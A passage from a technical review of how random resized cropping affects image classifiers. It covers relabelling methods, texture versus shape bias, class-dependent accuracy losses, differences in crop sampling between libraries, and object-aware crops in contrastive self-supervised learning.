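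During training, the program averages the scores of the cells that a random crop covers and converts the averages into class probabilities. These probabilities replace the original label in the cross-entropy loss. For the ox photograph, a crop of the barn should have a label that is mostly "barn", while a crop that includes both the ox and the barn has a mixed label.

The teacher can recognise several objects in a photograph even though each of its training images had only one label. Yun and colleagues explain this with the same property of cross-entropy that leads a classifier to associate grass with cows. If similar photographs show both an ox and a barn, and half are labelled "ox" and half "barn", the classifier minimises its loss by giving each label a probability of 50%.

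ReLabel raised the top-1 accuracy of ResNet-50 from 77.5% to 78.9%. The labels differ from the originals in two ways, since they depend on the region and can include several classes. Yun and colleagues tested each change separately:

| Labels | Depend on the crop | Allow several classes | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | No | 77.5% |
| Teacher's single label for the photograph | No | No | 77.5% |
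| Teacher's single label for the crop | Yes | No | 78.4% |
| Teacher's mixed label for the photograph | No | Yes | 78.5% |
| ReLabel | Yes | Yes | 78.9% |

Replacing the original labels with the teacher's first choices did not improve accuracy (second row). Localizing the labels added 0.9 points and mixing the classes added 1.0, but the two together added only 1.4, so their benefits partly overlap. Some of the gain from mixed labels may have little to do with extra objects. Label smoothing, which moves a tenth of the label's weight evenly to other classes regardless of what is in the picture, also raised accuracy, to 78.0%.

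Another experiment better isolates the value of localized labels. The photographs in COCO come with the labels and exact outlines of all objects from 80 classes. Yun and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 with every crop labelled with all the objects in the full photograph, and another with each crop labelled from the outlines inside it. Both used correct human annotations. Localized labels raised mean average precision from 69.0 to 73.2, and from 76.6 to 80.9 with the larger ResNet-101. This metric measures how well a classifier ranks the pictures that contain each class above the rest. Labels for objects outside the crop were evidently harmful, at least in photographs as crowded as COCO's.

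### ReLabel and misleading backgrounds

Yun and colleagues also tested their ResNet-50s on the background challenge, Xiao and colleagues' worst-case test. The other columns show accuracy on adversarial examples, on photographs that modern classifiers often misclassify (ImageNet-A), and on corrupted photographs. The CutMix augmentation pastes part of one photograph into another and mixes their labels.

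| Training | Background challenge | Adversarial changes | ImageNet-A | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 25.9% | 25.7% | 4.9% | 27.9% |
| ReLabel | 34.6% | 31.3% | 7.1% | 28.1% |
| ReLabel and CutMix | 34.1% | 42.4% | 11.4% | 47.5% |

ReLabel improved the score on the background challenge by 8.7 points, more than on any other test. Adding CutMix greatly improved the scores on all the other tests, but not on this one. Yun and colleagues attribute the gain to the localized labels. The result fits that explanation, but they did not run the background test on the versions with only one of the two changes. Mixed labels or the teacher's much larger training set may also have contributed. With ReLabel, the network still failed on almost two thirds of the test.

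The labels are also imperfect. When a crop did not overlap the object's box, the label's highest class probability was just under 0.6 on average. This may be appropriate if the crop contains another object, such as the barn, but it would be too confident for a crop of bare grass. The teacher processes the whole photograph before its scores are divided into cells, and its features draw on large regions, so a cell over grass can have a high score for "cow" because a cow stands beside it. The probabilities must also add up to 1, so the label cannot indicate that a crop contains none of the 1,000 classes.

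The method also depends on a good teacher. With the weakest teacher tested, EfficientNet-B1, ResNet-50 reached 76.1% accuracy, lower than with the original labels. Averaging ReLabel's labels with the original ones lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 78.3%.

### Asking a teacher about every crop

Knowledge distillation avoids the leak from neighbouring regions. It trains a network (the student) to reproduce the output of one or more stronger networks (the teachers). In *MEAL V2*, Shen and Savvides (2020) gave each random crop to several teachers and used the average of their probabilities as its label instead of the original label. In one of their examples, the label is "tench", but a person takes up more of the photograph than the fish. A crop that shows only the person would normally keep the label "tench", but the teachers' probabilities depend on what the crop shows.

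The student was a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet in the usual way. Its accuracy reached 80.67%, compared with 76.15% for the standard PyTorch version. This gain is larger than ReLabel's, but Shen and Savvides combined several teachers and started from a different baseline, so the figures don't show which way of labelling crops is better.

It is also unclear how much of the gain from distillation comes from correcting the labels of bad crops. Shen and Savvides say distillation also helps because it handles photographs of several objects and shows the student how similar classes are. After comparing four classes, they judged class similarity to be the main factor. Accuracy rose from 80% to 92% for standard poodles and from 58% to 66% for toy poodles, but only from 90% to 94% for tench and not at all for jays.

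Shen and Savvides expect the teacher's output to "reflect what the input patch really is". For background-only crops, whether it does depends on how the teacher was trained. Suppose the teacher trained on random crops with ordinary labels, and 60% of its grass-only crops had the label "cow". By the earlier derivation, its best prediction for bare grass is 60% "cow". The teacher's labels vary less from crop to crop than the original labels, but a student that matches them learns the same association between grass and cows that it would learn, on average, from the originals.

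Distillation takes more computing than ReLabel because its teachers must process every crop in every pass, while ReLabel's teacher processes each photograph once. In a comparison by Yun and colleagues, distillation from a single large teacher, EfficientNet-B7, reached 79.0% and took 78 days on one graphics processor, while ReLabel reached 78.8% in 13.6 days.

### Learning where the objects are during training

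A third method needs no teacher. In *Spatial Consistency Loss for Training Multi-Label Classifiers from Single-Label Annotations*, Verelst, Rubenstein and colleagues (2022) trained networks to list all the objects in a photograph when the training data name only one. In their example, a photograph of zebras and a giraffe is labelled only as zebras. If a crop contains just the giraffe, ordinary training wrongly teaches the network that the crop contains a zebra and no giraffe.

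Their method stores a coarse map for each photograph and class, which records where the network has found that class in earlier passes. At the start, the map for the labelled class has the value 1 everywhere, and the maps for all other classes have the value 0. After each pass, the program updates the part that the latest crop covered:

new value = 0.8 × old value + 0.2 × network's current score

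If the network keeps giving "zebra" a score of 0.1 in one corner, the stored value there falls from 1 to 0.82 after one update and to about 0.20 after ten. An added spatial consistency loss penalises differences between the network's current scores and the stored values for the same region. On a crop of that corner, this loss then discourages a high score for "zebra". Another part of the loss still uses the original label, so the method offsets the wrong label without removing it.

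The main experiment used COCO, with one randomly chosen correct label per photograph. A ResNet-50 that treated every unlisted class as absent scored 66.9 in mean average precision, and one trained with the new method scored 72.1. With complete labels, the score was 79.3. A simpler version of the method, which stored one running average per class for the whole photograph instead of maps, reached 71.6, so most of the 5.2-point gain did not depend on the maps. Both versions also stopped penalising the network for classes that were probably present but unlisted.

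Verelst and colleagues also varied the minimum crop area. Random cropping made the ordinary network worse on COCO but improved the networks trained with either kind of running average. This supports their explanation that crops without the labelled object are misleading training examples. Bouchacourt and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, where cropping helped a network with ordinary labels. The datasets probably explain the difference. COCO photographs contain 2.9 of the listed classes on average, and the randomly chosen label may refer to a small object near the edge.

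On ImageNet, where most photographs have only one valid label, the method made little difference. Top-1 accuracy was 76.9% with or without it, and mean average precision on the ReaL labels rose from 81.4 to 82.2. Verelst and colleagues did not test the networks on changed backgrounds, so it is unknown whether the better labels also made the networks rely less on the background.

### Changing the crop or softening its label

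Simpler remedies need neither a teacher nor stored maps. One lowers the label's confidence when a crop is small and spreads the remaining probability over the other classes. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) extended this method from cropping to other augmentations. The method helped when one type of augmentation dominated the training, but the advantage disappeared when training combined many types, as modern recipes do.

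Another remedy is to make sure some of the object is usually in view. *CropMix* (Han, Petersson and colleagues, 2022) blends two to four crops of different sizes from the same photograph into one training picture. With three crops, the largest covers at least 67% of the photograph. If the crops were square, that would be enough to include the object in both cases of the worked example. The picture's label is therefore less likely to be wrong, while the smaller crops still supply close-ups.

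CropMix raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 with basic training from 76.6% to 77.6%. On a test with randomly replaced backgrounds, accuracy rose only from 58.8% to 59.3%. Across seven combinations of network and training recipe, the improvement on that test ranged from 0.2 to 1.75 points. Blending in a large crop brings back the object but also its usual surroundings, which may be why the gains are small. (For networks that learn without labels, *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation* (2021) instead places the crops around automatically detected objects.)

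The most direct remedy is to avoid small crops. *DeiT III* replaced the random resized crop with a simpler one that keeps much more of the photograph, which clearly improved accuracy when the network trained on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 14 million images. A dataset that large needs less variety from augmentation. On the usual ImageNet, however, Hermann and colleagues found that raising the minimum crop area made a ResNet-50 less biased towards texture but also less accurate.

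## How crop size changes texture reliance and accuracy

A crop can mislead a network even when it shows only the labelled object. A close-up of a cow's flank is correctly labelled "cow", but it shows the animal's hide without its outline. Hermann and colleagues proposed that training on many such crops makes shape a less reliable cue than texture. Their experiments showed that small crops strengthen the preference for texture on cue-conflict images and also raise average accuracy.

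### Learning shape and texture separately

Before they turned to cropping, Hermann and colleagues checked whether networks simply find texture easier to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images that each had a shape label and a texture label. Some networks learned to predict the shape and others the texture. The researchers compared how accurate the networks became, how quickly they learned and how many examples they needed.

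They did this with three collections:

- The cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues.
- Navon figures, which are large letters built from small copies of another letter. In a large H made of small S's, H is the shape and S is the texture.
- ImageNet-C, with the object's class as the shape and the kind of damage, such as fog or noise, as the texture.

The comparison is fairest with the Navon figures, because the shape and texture tasks use the same 26 letters and differ only in scale. Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned them faster and from fewer examples. The supplement to *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias* reports that a BagNet limited to 17-pixel patches did worse on shape than on texture, so the shape task seems to require more than small details.

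Hermann and colleagues concluded that the preference for texture comes from training on ImageNet and not from the design of convolutional networks. In another test, consistent with this, they replaced every convolution in a ResNet-50 with a local form of attention, and the shape bias hardly changed (20.2%, against 23.2% with convolutions).

The experiment is limited because only one cue predicted the label in each training run, whereas in ImageNet both usually do. A network that can learn either cue alone may still rely more on one of them when both are available.

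### Crops that break up the outline

The hypothesis about cropping concerns large objects near the centre of the picture, which are common in ImageNet. Bouchacourt and colleagues automatically located the foreground object in each training photograph. The objects were mostly central, with bounding boxes that covered between 31% and 74% of the picture.

A small calculation shows how often random crops cut into such an object. Suppose a square picture has sides of length 1, and a square object with sides of length 0.6 sits in its centre, covering 36% of the area. Assume again that all crops are square, with areas spread evenly between 8% and 100% of the picture. None of these crops can miss the object. A crop whose side c is below 0.6 is too small to contain all of it, and a crop with a side of 0.8 or more always contains all of it. For sizes in between:

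P(crop contains the whole object) = ((c − 0.6)/(1 − c))²

A crop with a side of 0.7, for example, has a probability of (0.1/0.3)², or 11%, of containing the whole object. Averaged over all crop areas, 47% of crops contain the whole object. The rest cut off different parts of it, so the visible outline keeps changing, while nearly every crop shows some of the object's surface. If the minimum crop area were 64%, the sides would be at least 0.8 and every crop would show the complete outline.

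To test the hypothesis, Hermann and colleagues trained four networks with random resized crops and again with centre crops, then measured the networks' shape bias on the cue-conflict images.

| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | Top-1 accuracy, random crops | Top-1 accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
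| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Training on random crops instead of centre crops lowered shape bias in all four networks, by 5 to 9 points. Random cropping explains only part of the preference for texture, because the networks trained on centre crops still gave more texture answers than shape answers. Kim and colleagues warn that shape bias can rise just because a network gets worse at recognising texture. That doesn't fully explain the higher shape bias with centre crops, because all four networks also gave more shape answers. For ResNet-50, shape answers rose from 11.7% to 16.3% of all images, and texture answers fell from 48.4% to 41.1%.

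Hermann and colleagues tracked Inception-ResNet v2 throughout training, and the version trained on centre crops gave more shape answers at every stage. This suggests that the networks trained on centre crops didn't favour shape just because they had learned less, although they were less accurate. Hermann and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 with minimum crop areas of 16%, 32%, 48% and 64% instead of the usual 8%. As the minimum area increased, shape bias rose and accuracy on ImageNet fell.

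These results are good evidence that small crops strengthen the preference for texture, at least as this test measures it, but weaker evidence that broken outlines are the reason. Raising the minimum crop area also means that fewer crops miss the object and that objects appear smaller in training. An experiment to separate these effects would have to vary how often crops cut the outline while keeping crop size the same.

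### Colour distortion, blur and noise

Hermann and colleagues also tried to weaken texture directly, using simple changes to the training pictures. Colour distortion shifts the colours or removes them, blur smooths away fine patterns, and noise covers them with random speckles. Each change affected a random half of the pictures. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, with random crops and with centre crops. (The second set of networks trained without mirrored pictures, so its starting point differs slightly from the earlier table.)

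| Added change | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | Top-1 accuracy, random crops | Top-1 accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 25.2% | 76.6% | 69.7% |
| Rotation by quarter turns | 19.4% | 19.1% | 75.7% | 70.7% |
| Cutout (erasing a square) | 21.4% | 20.3% | 76.9% | 71.5% |
| Edge filter | 24.8% | 25.1% | 71.2% | 52.4% |
| Blur | 25.2% | 29.6% | 75.8% | 68.6% |
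| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 33.3% | 76.9% | 69.9% |
| Noise | 30.7% | 42.2% | 75.6% | 67.7% |

Noise had the largest effect, and colour distortion was the only one of the three that did not lower accuracy. Cutout erases part of the object and rotation turns its outline, so both make shape vary more from picture to picture while leaving most of the texture usable. Both lowered shape bias by 5 to 6 points with centre crops, but neither lowered it noticeably with random crops, where outlines already varied a lot. This fits the hypothesis about outlines, although Hermann and colleagues did not design the comparison to test it.

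They next added the changes one after another, starting from an ordinary ResNet-50 trained for 90 epochs (passes through ImageNet). Besides shape bias, they measured top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs, hand-drawn sketches of the same classes, and Stylized-ImageNet.

| Training, each row adding to the one above | Shape bias | ImageNet | Sketches | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
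| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% | 9.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% | 11.1% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% | 12.6% |
| Minimum crop area of 64% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Changes to 75% of pictures | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% | 15.1% |
| 270 passes | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% | 14.9% |

The last network gave more shape answers than texture answers without training on pictures in the style of paintings. It gave the shape answer on 38.3% of the images and the texture answer on 23.3%, for a shape bias of 62.2%. It gave neither answer on the remaining 38.4%.

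Raising the minimum crop area had the largest effect of any step on shape bias (12.6 points) and also reduced accuracy the most (2.4 points). It is doubtful whether the later steps are worth the lost accuracy. From the row with noise to the last row, shape bias rose by 26 points and ImageNet accuracy fell by almost 5, but accuracy on sketches improved by less than one point. Most of the gain on sketches came from colour distortion, which did not reduce ImageNet accuracy.

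Longer training with colour distortion and blur may avoid the loss of accuracy. In another experiment, Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 1,000 passes through the training data with random crops, colour distortion and blur. Its shape bias was 40.4%, compared with 21.9% for an ordinary network in the same experiment, and its accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 75.8%.

These methods may partly change how a network uses its features rather than which features it has. Hermann and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs with centre crops, and trained a simple classifier to identify the shape in cue-conflict images from the network's last convolutional layer. The classifier was right 66.2% of the time for shape, and 80.9% when it had to identify texture instead. The network itself gave the shape answer far less than 66.2% of the time, so it evidently had shape information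 that it did not use in its decisions. Mummadi and colleagues' experiment with frozen weights gave similar evidence.

### How reliable a cue is during training

Hermann and colleagues' explanation rests on a more general idea, that a network learns to rely on whichever cue most reliably predicts the label during training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this idea without cropping in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They added an artificial texture to each training picture and controlled how often it matched the label.

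"Early cue precision" is their term for the probability p that the texture matches the label early in training. They also express it as information. With K classes, and with mismatched textures spread evenly over the other classes, the texture provides this many bits of information about the label:

I = log₂ K + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ ((1 − p)/(K − 1))

With ten classes, identifying the label takes 3.32 bits of information. A texture that matches the label 10% of the time provides none, because that is the rate expected by chance. At 50% it provides 0.74 bits, at 75% it provides 1.72, and at 100% it provides all 3.32.

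The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Park and colleagues trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 with different values of p, then tested them on pictures whose texture belonged to a different class from the object. In a second stage, they trained the same networks on pictures whose texture strongly predicted the label. The table gives averages over both networks.

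| Texture matched the label in early training | Object answers | Texture answers | Object answers after one pass of the second stage | Texture answers after one pass of the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 29.0% | 1.7% | 94.1% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

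The more reliable the texture was, the more the networks used it. Even a texture that matched only half the time determined more than half of the answers. But one pass of the second stage removed most of the benefit of early training, and after 48 passes every network classified by texture every time. The result supports the idea's claim about reliability much better than its claim about timing, since recent training mattered more than early training. Similarly, in experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet undid most of what the networks had learned from stylized images.

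Park and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained only a simple classifier on top of seven fixed sets of image features, most of them from pretrained networks. As p rose from 10% to 100%, accuracy on the conflicting pictures fell from 56.9% to 11.4%, and from 70.4% to 28.2% when the texture was fainter.

They also trained classifiers on degraded pictures in which the texture still predicted the label perfectly. These classifiers got only 5.6% of the conflicting pictures right. Lower picture quality therefore does not by itself reduce reliance on a shortcut. Blur and noise presumably helped in Hermann and colleagues' experiments because they made the texture less useful for predicting the label.

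This supports the general principle, but it is only indirect evidence about random cropping. The textures were artificial overlays, and even the best networks trained in full recognised fewer than a third of the objects in the conflicting pictures. Park and colleagues limit their conclusions to controlled changes of this kind.

### Why small crops remain in use

Developers usually choose a crop size by its effect on average accuracy, but average accuracy on ordinary photographs does not show whether a classifier relies on texture. The accuracy gained from small crops depends on the length of training. In *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, Chou (2026) trained 522 small vision transformers of the same type on ImageNet, varying the training length and the distribution of crop sizes. ("Inception crop" is another name for the random resized crop.) The table gives top-1 accuracy in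 percent, averaged over three networks per setting, with crops drawn by PyTorch's method.

| Passes through the data | Minimum area 2.5% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67.08 | 67.35 | 68.26 | 68.74 | 69.26 | 69.67 |
| 60 | 74.35 | 74.77 | 74.86 | 75.08 | 75.20 | 75.55 |
| 90 | 76.81 | 76.92 | 77.21 | 77.21 | 77.35 | 77.16 |
| 150 | 78.58 | 78.64 | 78.75 | 78.70 | 78.51 | 78.43 |
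| 300 | 79.80 | 79.73 | 79.62 | 79.18 | 79.13 | 78.86 |

After 30 passes through the training data, the best minimum crop area was 25%, the largest in this comparison, and other crop distributions that favoured large crops did even better. After 90 passes, the settings from 10% to 25% were practically tied, and after 300, the best was 5% or less. The overall trend held with the corrected ReaL labels and in a partial repetition with a different optimisation method.

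Chou suggests that small crops may delay the point at which a network starts to memorise its training pictures. A short training run ends before that point, so small crops only make the task harder, but in a long run they keep the pictures varied enough for the network to go on learning. This would explain why small crops are still used, since the most accurate networks train for a long time.

The table gives no reason to use the smallest crops for short training runs of this transformer. This may not hold for other designs, such as convolutional networks, which Chou did not test. He also did not measure shape bias or the use of backgrounds, so his results do not show how training length affects either.

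A saliency map marks the parts of a picture that most affect the score for a class. Chou expected crop size to influence how concentrated these maps are, but when he tested this, he found no link. Longer training made the maps more concentrated, whatever crops the network had trained on.

### TensorFlow draws more small crops than PyTorch

Chou began this work because he could not reproduce a published result. He traced the discrepancy to a difference between random resized crop in PyTorch and in TensorFlow, another widely used software library. PyTorch draws the crop's area first, with all areas equally likely. TensorFlow draws the aspect ratio r and then the height h, with all heights in the allowed range equally likely, and sets the width to r × h.

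The area is then r × h², so equal steps in height do not correspond to equal steps in area. Going from a height of 0.3 to 0.4 adds much less area than going from 0.8 to 0.9, yet both steps receive the same number of crops. Small areas are therefore more common. If a is the minimum area and crops that do not fit are ignored, the share of crops smaller than A is:

PyTorch: (A − a)/(1 − a)

TensorFlow: (√A − √a)/(1 − √a)

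For a minimum area of 5%, TensorFlow's default, the formulas give these shares:

| Crop covers less than | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the picture | 5% | 12% |
| 25% of the picture | 21% | 36% |
| 50% of the picture | 47% | 62% |

With this minimum, Chou's transformers reached 65.55% accuracy after 30 passes with TensorFlow's method and 67.35% with PyTorch's. After 300 passes, when small crops are useful, both methods reached about 79.7%. TensorFlow's code had been essentially unchanged for nine years, and Chou believes the difference from the original description was unintentional.

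Two networks that both use "random resized crops" with the same minimum area may therefore have been trained on quite different images. This probably affects Hermann and colleagues' table too, because they trained AlexNet and VGG16 in PyTorch but took their ResNet-50 from a code base in the TensorFlow family. The comparison between random and centre crops within each network is still valid, but part of the difference between networks may come from the software.

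Chou also found evidence that the smallest 5% of crops are the feature of the distribution that matters most. To adjust these without a hard minimum, he drew crop areas so that the share of crops covering less than a fraction A of the picture was A^α. With α = 1.551, 5% of crops cover less than 14.5% of the picture, the same as with PyTorch's method and a minimum of 10%. This gained 0.4 points after 30 passes and lost 0.2 after 300. He recommends such distributions because they lose less when the crop size does not suit the length of training.

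Random cropping can also fail to improve accuracy when the crops are very small. Bouchacourt and colleagues kept the usual range of crop sizes, 8% to 100% of the image, but sampled small crops more often, so that the average crop covered about 16%. Their ResNet-18 then reached 63.7% accuracy, about the same as without random crops.

### Classes that lose accuracy

Accuracy can fall in some classes even when the average rises. Bouchacourt and colleagues compared each of five networks trained with random resized crops with each of five trained on fixed central crops, making 25 comparisons. On average, 12.3% of the 1,000 classes did worse with random crops. Some of these losses are probably due to chance, because each class has only 50 test photographs, so one photograph changes its accuracy by two percentage points. But 17 classes did worse in more than 70% of the comparisons. The largest losses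 were 22.0 points for cassette players and 21.2 for maillots (a kind of swimsuit). The researchers found no pattern in the list, which also includes mashed potato, missiles and brain coral.

In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) measured the losses more precisely by training 20 ResNet-50s at each of many minimum crop areas. As the minimum fell from 100% to 8%, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on barn spiders fell from 68% to 46%, and on academic gowns from 62% to 40%.

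A statistical test of the hypothesis that cropping had helped rejected it for 4.5% of classes at the 95% confidence level and for 2.6% at the 99% level. The 99% result is more convincing because the test would wrongly flag about 10 of the 1,000 classes at that level if cropping made no difference to any class, and it flagged 26. A vision transformer had fewer such classes (0.7% at the 99% level), and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, had almost none.

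The losses can also carry over to other tasks. Balestriero and colleagues froze the features of their ResNet-50s and trained a new classifier on iNaturalist, which has 10,000 classes. Cropping during the original training lowered accuracy on one of these classes from 70% to 30%. Weight decay, another common training method, which keeps a network's weights small, has a similar side effect. It failed the same test in 15.3% of classes for ResNet-50.

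Their explanation is that cropping can change an image's correct label, and that the crop size at which this happens depends on the class. They proved a simple version of this. If some training crops no longer match their assigned labels, and a network still learns to predict those labels for every training crop, then the network's rule must differ from the correct one.

Cropping can affect accuracy much more in some classes than in others. In *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, Angelakis and Rass (2024) trained ResNet-50s on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and cut the sides of every training picture by the same percentage. Accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% when the crops removed 36% of each side. Accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% when the crops removed 10%, and it was near zero at 43%. The decline was so steep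 partly because every crop was the same size, so with large cuts the networks never saw a whole garment in training. A Swin transformer was more robust to cropping or responded to it differently.

### Losses that come from the labels

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that much of the reported damage comes from ImageNet's labels. They trained ResNet-50s with different minimum crop areas and scored them twice, with the original labels and with the ReaL labels, which accept any correct answer. For each class, they compared accuracy at the usual 8% minimum with accuracy at that class's best setting.

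With the original labels, 83 classes lost more than 4 points, compared with only 37 with the ReaL labels, where no class lost more than 11. For the 50 classes with the largest original losses, the average drop shrank from 5 points to 1. Barn spiders, one of the most extreme cases, did best with the smallest crops when scored with the ReaL labels. The remaining losses are, if anything, overstated, because picking the best setting for each class separately favors settings that scored well by chance.

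Kirichenko and colleagues then examined which classes the networks confused more often when they trained on small crops. They left out animals, whose labels contain many errors, and sorted the confusions among the most affected classes by type:

| Type of confusion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar but distinct objects | 53% | Frying pan and wok |
| Objects that often appear together | 21% | Academic gown and mortarboard |
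| Two names for practically the same thing | 16% | "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | Bath towel and pillow |

When two labels mean the same thing, crop size only changes which one the network predicts, which isn't really an error. The gown and the mortarboard are a more serious case, and a shortcut in the strict sense. A crop of a graduation photograph may contain only the cap and still have the label "academic gown", so the network learns to predict "academic gown" for a mortarboard alone. Towels and pillows fit Hermann and colleagues' hypothesis, because a crop from the middle of either one shows cloth and no outline.

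### Cropping some classes less

When Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping the classes that cropping had harmed, accuracy on those classes fell further. Kirichenko and colleagues explain this result using cars and wheels as an example. A small crop of a car can look just like a photograph from the class "wheel", so the network learns to call wheels "car". Leaving the wheel photographs uncropped doesn't remove the misleading crops of cars, so the cropping needs to change for the class "car" instead.

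They therefore looked for classes that networks wrongly predicted more often when trained on small crops. For each of these classes, they picked the minimum crop area that led to the fewest mistakes, counting both other objects mistaken for the class and members of the class that the network missed. All other classes kept the usual 8% minimum.

| Cropping | All classes | 50 most affected classes | Other 950 classes |
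|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum area 8% for all | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Minimum area 60% for all | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| No random crops for affected classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Adjusted for 10 classes | 76.7% | 55.0% | 77.8% |
| Adjusted for 50 classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Adjusting the crop size for 50 classes recovered nearly half of the accuracy that the affected classes lost to small crops, and average accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. With a small vision transformer, adjusting it for ten classes raised accuracy on the affected classes from 52.3% to 55.5%. The true gains may be a little smaller, because Kirichenko and colleagues chose the adjustments using the same validation photographs they used to measure accuracy. The method also requires first training several networks to find which classes need a different crop size.

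*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) describes another remedy, which treats training as a game between two players. In tests on five datasets, it reduced how much augmentation widened the gaps in accuracy between classes. Neither remedy targets texture. Kirichenko and colleagues measured confusions between classes and did not test whether their adjusted networks relied more on shape.

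## Learning without labels from pairs of crops

Random crops can also mislead a network in self-supervised learning, which uses no labels. Many self-supervised methods learn by comparing two crops of the same photograph. If only one crop shows the object, the network learns to connect the object with its surroundings.

### The contrastive loss

Contrastive learning is one family of such methods. It takes two random crops of a photograph, usually changes their colours as well, and has the network turn each crop into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists for these two crops (a positive pair) similar, and makes them different from the lists for crops of other photographs (the negatives). Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two lists, so it ranges from −1 to 1. MoCo-v2, a widely used contrastive method, minimises this loss for each crop:

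L = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the crop's similarity to its partner, each sᵢ is its similarity to one negative, and the constant τ (the temperature) sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose τ is 0.2 and there are four negatives, each with a similarity of 0.1. If the partner's similarity is 0.9, the loss is 0.07. If the partner's similarity is also 0.1, the network does not distinguish the partner from the negatives, and the loss is 1.61.

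This is the cross-entropy loss again, used here to identify which crop comes from the same photograph. After training, researchers usually freeze the network and use labelled pictures to train a simple linear classifier on its features. The accuracies below come from this procedure unless stated otherwise.

Two related methods, BYOL and SwAV, use no explicit negatives. BYOL trains a network to predict the features of one crop from those of the other. SwAV sorts crops into clusters and predicts one crop's cluster from the other crop.

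### A dog and a patch of sand

One crop of a photograph of a dog on a beach may show the dog, and another only sand. To lower the loss, the network has to give both crops similar features. If some sand is visible around the dog, the network can do this by encoding the sand and ignoring the dog. If the dog fills its crop, the network can learn to associate dogs with sand, or use something else the crops share, such as the light.

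The earlier result about cross-entropy shows how strong the association becomes. Suppose the network has to choose the partner of a sand-only crop from two candidates, a dog and a cow, and the dog is correct in 80% of such cases. The loss is lowest when the network gives the dog a probability of 80%. For that, exp(s/τ) must be four times as large for the dog as for the cow, so the dog's similarity to sand must exceed the cow's by τ ln 4, or 0.28 when τ = 0.2. The network has then learned how often dogs and cows appear with sand, not what either animal looks like.

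Negatives can weaken the association if many of them also show beaches, because sand then no longer identifies the right photograph and the network has to use other evidence.

Crop size affects both kinds of mistake. According to *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025), a larger crop is more likely to mix different kinds of content, such as dog and sand. Two smaller crops of the same photograph are more likely to show different things.

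### Scenes with several objects

In ImageNet, most objects are large and central, and only about 8% of standard random crops miss them. Aubret, Triesch and Teulière estimated in *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2026) how often two crops of the same ImageNet photograph show different things. They drew a million pairs and compared the classes that a trained ResNet-50 predicted for the two crops. When crops could be as small as 8% of the image, the predicted classes differed in roughly 15% of the pairs. Their examples include a mug paired with food, and grass paired with a hedgehog.

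The two estimates agree fairly well. If each crop independently had an 8% chance of missing the object, exactly one crop would miss it in 2 × 0.08 × 0.92, or 14.7%, of pairs. Misses are not independent, since they are more common in photographs with small objects. The ResNet-50 also makes mistakes.

Scenes with several objects produce more mismatches, because two crops can each show a complete object and still have nothing in common. Mishra, Shah and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Object-aware Cropping for Self-Supervised Learning*, using 212,753 photographs from Open Images that contain about 12 objects each. MoCo-v2 reached a mean average precision of 49.8, which was 16.5 points below the 66.3 of a network trained with labels. On ImageNet the gap was 8.7 points, with top-1 accuracies of 67.5% and 76.2%, although the two measures are not strictly comparable.

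Mishra and colleagues attribute the larger gap to random crops that contain too little of the objects. One of their checks does not fit this explanation well, since the gap was about the same for small and large objects. They suggest that below a certain size, random crops miss most objects anyway.

### Cropping around objects found without labels

Their remedy is to take both crops from around the same object. They use LOD, an algorithm that finds likely objects in a large image collection without using labels. It proposes up to ten rectangles for each photograph, and the training program picks one at random. The first crop comes from inside this rectangle, and the second comes from inside a version enlarged by 10% of the picture's size, so the second crop can include some of the surroundings.

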